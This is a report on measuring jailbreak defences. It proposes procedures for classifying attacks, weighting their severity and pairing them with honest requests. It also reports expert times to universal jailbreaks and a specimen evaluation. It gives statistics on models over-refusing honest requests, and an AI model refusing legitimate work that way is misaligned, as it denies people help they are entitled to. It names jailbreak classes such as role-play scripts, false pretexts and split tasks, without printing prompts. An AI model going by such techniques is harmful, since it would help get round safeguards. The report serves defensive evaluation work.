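1. Before testing, the evaluator defines the classes of attack, gives each a severity weight, and states what counts as a success. Setting these afterwards would make it easy to choose the definitions that give the best result.
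2. The evaluator builds a fixed set of attacks, keeps it private and never changes it. This set shows what each new defence does to known attacks.
3. After each change of defence, skilled testers build a second set of attacks aimed at the new defence. They get the same time and money each round, because a larger budget would raise the success rate by itself.
4. The evaluator reports the success rate for each class in both sets, with a confidence interval.
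5. The evaluator estimates how often real attackers use each class, then publishes the mix of successful attacks beside the total.

An evaluation should put each attack in only one class. Maple and colleagues sort attacks into 17 classes by the mechanism that mainly makes each one work. Adaptive search should not be its own class, because it can produce attacks of any kind. A row for attacks that fit no class is also useful, because if their number grows, the list of classes is out of date.

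An evaluation must not count an attack as successful when the reply sounds cooperative but gives no harmful help. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI checks whether the model really complied, whether the reply serves the attacker's goal, and how many points it covers from a list written for that goal.

Confidence intervals matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 failures it could be as high as 0.3%. These limits assume independent attempts, and ten rewordings of one request are not independent. Maple and colleagues had only 24 requests for each type of harm and transformed them repeatedly. They are withholding each model's results by class until they can give margins of error that also cover their judge's mistakes.

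### Choosing severity weights

The harm from a successful attack depends mostly on what the attacker wanted, so an evaluator should report results for subjects such as biology and fraud separately. Within a subject, classes of attack can still differ in harm, for example because a cipher makes the model's answers less accurate.

Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm in each subject when deciding which results were safe to publish. They asked how severe, widespread and reversible that harm would be, whether the content has a lawful use, and whether attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information or by a lack of materials. The same questions would help experts set severity weights.

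*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating individual jailbreaks on the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. An evaluator should not use the whole rating as a severity weight. Easier attacks attract more attempts, so a calculation that also counts attempts would count ease of deployment twice.

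### Pairing attacks with honest requests

A model can stop attacks that look like legitimate requests by refusing everyone who asks about the subject. Testers can detect this by pairing each attack with an honest request of the same form. For example, if an attacker falsely claims permission to test a company's network, the paired request comes from someone who has permission and wants the same help. Real requests from security workers, used with their consent, are better than invented ones because they contain the alarming words that honest specialists use.

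Suppose a test of 200 pairs gives these results:

| | Honest request refused | Honest request answered |
|---|---|---|
| Attack refused | 90 | 40 |
| Attack answered | 10 | 60 |

The model refuses 65% of attacks, but also 50% of the paired honest requests. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 22. If the developer had measured false positives on recipes and homework questions, the rate might have been 1%, and the model would have seemed excellent at recognising attackers.

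If the two requests in a pair have identical text, the test should include whatever else the real system can use to tell them apart, such as the account's age or proof of the user's identity.

The MLCommons benchmark compares harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, so it does not measure how many honest users the model refuses. Maple and colleagues recognise this problem and advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, since a model that does nothing would count as safe.

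Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. But a combined score can stay the same when a model refuses more of both, so the separate rates are worth reporting too.

### When experts cannot tell who is honest

In a designed test, the evaluator knows which requests are attacks because the testers wrote them. Reviewers of real traffic often can't tell, as Talos found even with complete logs.

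Reviewers should be able to answer "unclear", and the evaluator should report a range. Suppose they examine 100 flagged accounts and judge 30 to be attackers, 50 honest and 20 unclear. Between 30% and 50% of the flags are correct. Making the reviewers guess would produce a single figure that looked more certain than it was.

Another option is to label the help a user asked for and how far the company has verified that user, since reviewers can observe both. The evaluator can then check whether the model followed the company's rules for such a user. This check doesn't show whether the rules are sensible, which depends on how much harm they prevent and how many honest people they affect.

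Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts handles unclear intent differently. Guru and colleagues add separate scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. If they multiplied the scores, a novice who accidentally built a self-spreading attack would score zero because they meant no harm. Adding them means the case still gets attention. The total measures how worrying a case is but doesn't predict harm, so it can't replace a severity weight.

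### Measuring attackers' effort

An evaluator can measure effort in time, queries, money or skill. In each case, the effort per success should include the effort spent on failed attempts. Suppose five testers each have up to eight hours. One succeeds after three hours, another after six, and the other three use all eight hours and fail. The successful testers took 4.5 hours on average, but the group spent 33 hours on two successes, or 16.5 hours per success.

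The measures don't always change together. Banning accounts makes an attack more expensive but doesn't necessarily increase the number of queries it takes. Automation can save a tester hours but use more queries, which give the developer more chances to notice the attack. Skill is hard to express as a number, but testers can give novices and experts the same task and compare how many succeed. Evaluators should also measure the effort of finding a jailbreak separately from the effort of reusing it, since most attackers may only need to copy one.

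### How long the UK's expert testers needed

The best-known figures on testers' time come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The institute has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. The table combines the report's figures with others from a talk by Xander Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreak testing, and from press reports on its tests in 2026.

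| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

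The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold increase. This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems. Testers broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the later system. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

A single break time for a whole model can mislead, because attackers can choose an easier subject or provider. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes the gap between ten minutes and five hours to developers' investment in protecting against a narrow set of biological requests. Davies also says some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

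According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The testers of GPT-5.6 Sol had access that ordinary users lack, which probably shortened the work. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks, but that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The procedure therefore calls for new attacks after every repair, since replaying the old ones would show only that OpenAI had fixed those.

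The 2026 figures can't show whether safeguards have improved since the earlier tests, because the subject and the testers' access differed. Testers' tools also change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack described earlier, which finds universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, experts could spend less time on each jailbreak even if no safeguard has become weaker. Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

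### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

Hours of testing are a poor measure of safety until someone relates them to harm. Clymer and colleagues did this in their 2025 misuse safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The developer uses the model described in the previous section to convert testers' effort into expected harm, then compares the result with a limit set in advance. After release, the developer repeats the estimate as new jailbreaks appear.

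Suppose a harmful project takes 20 days without safeguards and needs 60 requests. Testers find that safeguards add two hours to each request, or 15 eight-hour days, and that replacing banned accounts takes another two days. The project now takes 37 days. If experts think that 30 of 100 attackers would spend 20 days on it but only 12 would spend 37, the safeguards cut the estimated number of successes from 30 to 12.

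Suppose the developer's limit is 15 successes. If testers later find a jailbreak that cuts the delay to half an hour per request, the project takes about 26 days. If 20 attackers would spend that long, the developer has exceeded the limit and must repair the weakness or restrict access.

To allow for displacement, the developer should use the delay for the easiest class of attack rather than an average across classes. If a project takes 40 days longer with disguised requests and five days longer with split tasks, an attacker who knows both methods loses only five days.

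The result depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long attackers would persist. It is still more useful for making decisions than a success rate alone, because others can see and challenge those guesses.

### Estimating the mix from real use

Testers choose how many attacks of each class to run, so their totals don't show what attackers do. Incident reports, random samples of traffic and bug bounties can all help, but each has a different bias.

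Incident reports are the best source on harm because they describe what attackers did with the help they got, but they overrepresent attacks that someone noticed and considered important. They can also show why frequency is a poor guide to severity. Few of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were used to seek help with moving between computers inside a victim's network, but those that were had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

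Reviewers can find attacks that filters missed by checking random samples of traffic, as platforms do to estimate prevalence, if they can recognise the attacks. Because attacks are rare, a company can make better use of reviewers' time by sampling flagged requests more heavily and correcting for this afterwards.

Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a million requests. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged requests and find 50 attacks, which implies about 500 among all those flagged. They also read 10,000 of the other 990,000 requests and find one attack, which implies that the filter missed about 99. But with only one case found, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 550. Reading people's conversations also intrudes on their privacy, and some business customers don't let the company keep them.

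Bug bounties and public competitions show what skilled people can achieve when they have a reason to try. The prize rules affect which attacks people submit, so the entries are a poor guide to how common each class is. They are more useful as a source of new attacks for the rebuilt set. The security startup Gray Swan takes the attacks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from such competitions.

### A specimen report

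This report is for an invented model and covers only requests for help with cyberattacks. Testers made 400 independent attempts per class in each set, and spent 40 hours per class building and running the rebuilt set, both before and after hardening. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Class of attack | Fixed set, before | Fixed set, after | Rebuilt set, before | Rebuilt set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
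| Disguised text | 12% (9–16) | 0.5% (0.1–1.8) | 20% (16–24) | 2% (1–4) |
| Role-play scripts | 15% (12–19) | 1% (0.4–2.5) | 24% (20–28) | 5% (3–8) |
| False pretexts | 10% (7–13) | 3% (2–5) | 18% (15–22) | 12% (9–16) |
| Split tasks | 8% (6–11) | 7% (5–10) | 12% (9–16) | 13% (10–17) |

The next table uses estimates of real attempts per month and the success rates from the rebuilt set. Each cell gives the figure before and after hardening.

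| Class of attack (severity weight) | Attempts | Expected successes | Share of successes | Paired honest requests refused | Tester hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text (1) | 100 → 50 | 20 → 1 | 11% → 1% | 5% → 30% | 0.5 → 5 |
| Role-play scripts (1) | 300 → 100 | 72 → 5 | 38% → 5% | 4% → 7% | 0.4 → 2 |
| False pretexts (2) | 400 → 400 | 72 → 48 | 38% → 52% | 6% → 15% | 0.6 → 0.8 |
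| Split tasks (4) | 200 → 300 | 24 → 39 | 13% → 42% | 3% → 3% | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| All | 1,000 → 850 | 188 → 93 | 100% | | |

The average success rate on the fixed set falls by 74%, from 11.3% to 2.9%. Expected successes fall by 51%, but expected harm falls by only 22%, from 332 to 258, because split tasks are now a much larger share of successful attacks. A developer who published only the fixed-set average would greatly overstate the gain.

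The rows for each attack class also help evaluators decide what to do next. Hardening had no measurable effect on split tasks. For false pretexts, it blocked another 6% of attacks but also another 9% of honest requests, so vetted access might work better than a stricter filter.

The report should also state how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. If attackers had made 450 attempts with split tasks after the hardening, instead of the estimated 300, harm would have risen slightly. The conclusion is less sensitive to the severity weight. A successful split task would have to do about nine times as much harm as a successful disguise, instead of the estimated four times, to cancel out the fall in harm. Experts who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree that it is below nine.

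### Security Cube

The survey *SoK* proposes a framework, Security Cube, that also replaces the single ASR with seven measures for attacks, three for defences and three for automated judges.

The attack measures include success rate, cost and how consistently an attack works across requests. Three measure how well it transfers between models, including the concentration index per attack (CIPA):

CIPA = Σ (success rate on model i / sum of success rates on all models)²

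CIPA is 1 for an attack that works 40% of the time on one of four models and never on the others, and 0.25 for an attack that works 10% of the time on all four. CIPA is useful for studying displacement because an attacker with a widely effective method can move to another model without learning anything new. It doesn't measure how often an attack works, since one that succeeded 90% of the time on all four models would also score 0.25.

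For defences, Security Cube measures the relative fall in attack success rate, the effect on ordinary tasks and the extra computation required. Like any rate measured on a fixed mix of attacks, the fall in attack success rate doesn't account for attackers switching methods. In the previous section's example, the defence would score 90% on this measure even though harm rises when 40 attackers switch. Tests on ordinary tasks may also miss refusals of honest requests that resemble attacks. Paired requests would reveal these refusals.

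One measure of an automated judge is the difference between the ASR based on its labels and the ASR based on human labels. A judge that misses ten successes and wrongly counts ten failures as successes would have a difference of zero. Security Cube therefore also measures agreement with human labels on individual replies, and it includes the judge's running cost.

Security Cube is more thorough than most earlier work, much of which measured attacks only by their success rate. But it doesn't weight attacks by severity or measure the mix of attacks in real use, so it complements the specimen report and can't replace it.

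### Objections

The procedure takes a lot of work. The specimen needs 6,400 attempts and 320 hours of testers' time, in addition to the honest requests. When attacks rarely succeed, testers need more attempts to measure a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 4,700 attempts on each version of the model. A smaller developer could run the fixed set on every release and rebuild only the attacks that matter most.

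Cisco proposes rules for directing this effort. Companies would hold back a release if it did worse against any of the three most effective attack procedures, and manually review any model whose ASR differed by more than 15 percentage points between single messages and conversations. The second rule would have required reviews of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite.

Publishing results by class could also help attackers choose a method. Maple and colleagues treat every disclosure as irreversible. They publish success rates for broad classes averaged across models, withhold the prompts, and let authorised auditors see the full evidence. But child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. Publishing rates for broad classes once the developer has fixed the worst weaknesses seems a reasonable compromise, since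 a determined attacker can learn much the same by experimenting.

Developers may have their own reasons not to disclose weaknesses in their models. Kahn reports that in June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak of Fable 5 by imposing export controls, and that Anthropic had to disable the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationalities. A company that expects such consequences has less reason to look for weaknesses or publish them, which is an argument for outside testing.

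No test can count successful attacks that nobody notices, but a developer can estimate their number by planting known attacks in its own traffic. If monitoring catches 120 of 200 planted attacks, or 60%, and also catches 90 real ones, there were probably about 150 real attacks, of which it missed 60. This estimate assumes that planted attacks are as easy to spot as real ones. If real attacks are harder to spot and monitoring catches only 30% of them, there were 300, of which it missed 210.

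Developers may train their models on the published classes of attack, or on the test itself. Maple and colleagues cite a finding that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately, and they keep their own attacks secret partly for this reason. To check for such training, an evaluator can ask people who have never seen the defence to write new attacks of the same classes. If the model resists the test's fixed set much better than the new attacks, the developer has probably trained it too narrowly.

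### Who already reports parts of this

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert time needed for a universal jailbreak |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Cost of reliably jailbreaking leading models |
| Gray Swan | Chance of a successful attack within one attempt, by subject |
| Maple and colleagues | Success by class, averaged across models, and the judge's error rates |
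| Artificial Analysis | Refusal of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones |
| Guru and colleagues | What banned users asked for, with risk scores |

Gray Swan puts the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in a single attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both very recent models.

Cisco wants companies to publish the attack success rate for each family of attack with every model release. Outside testers can measure these rates, but only developers have the traffic needed to estimate how often people use each family on their models.
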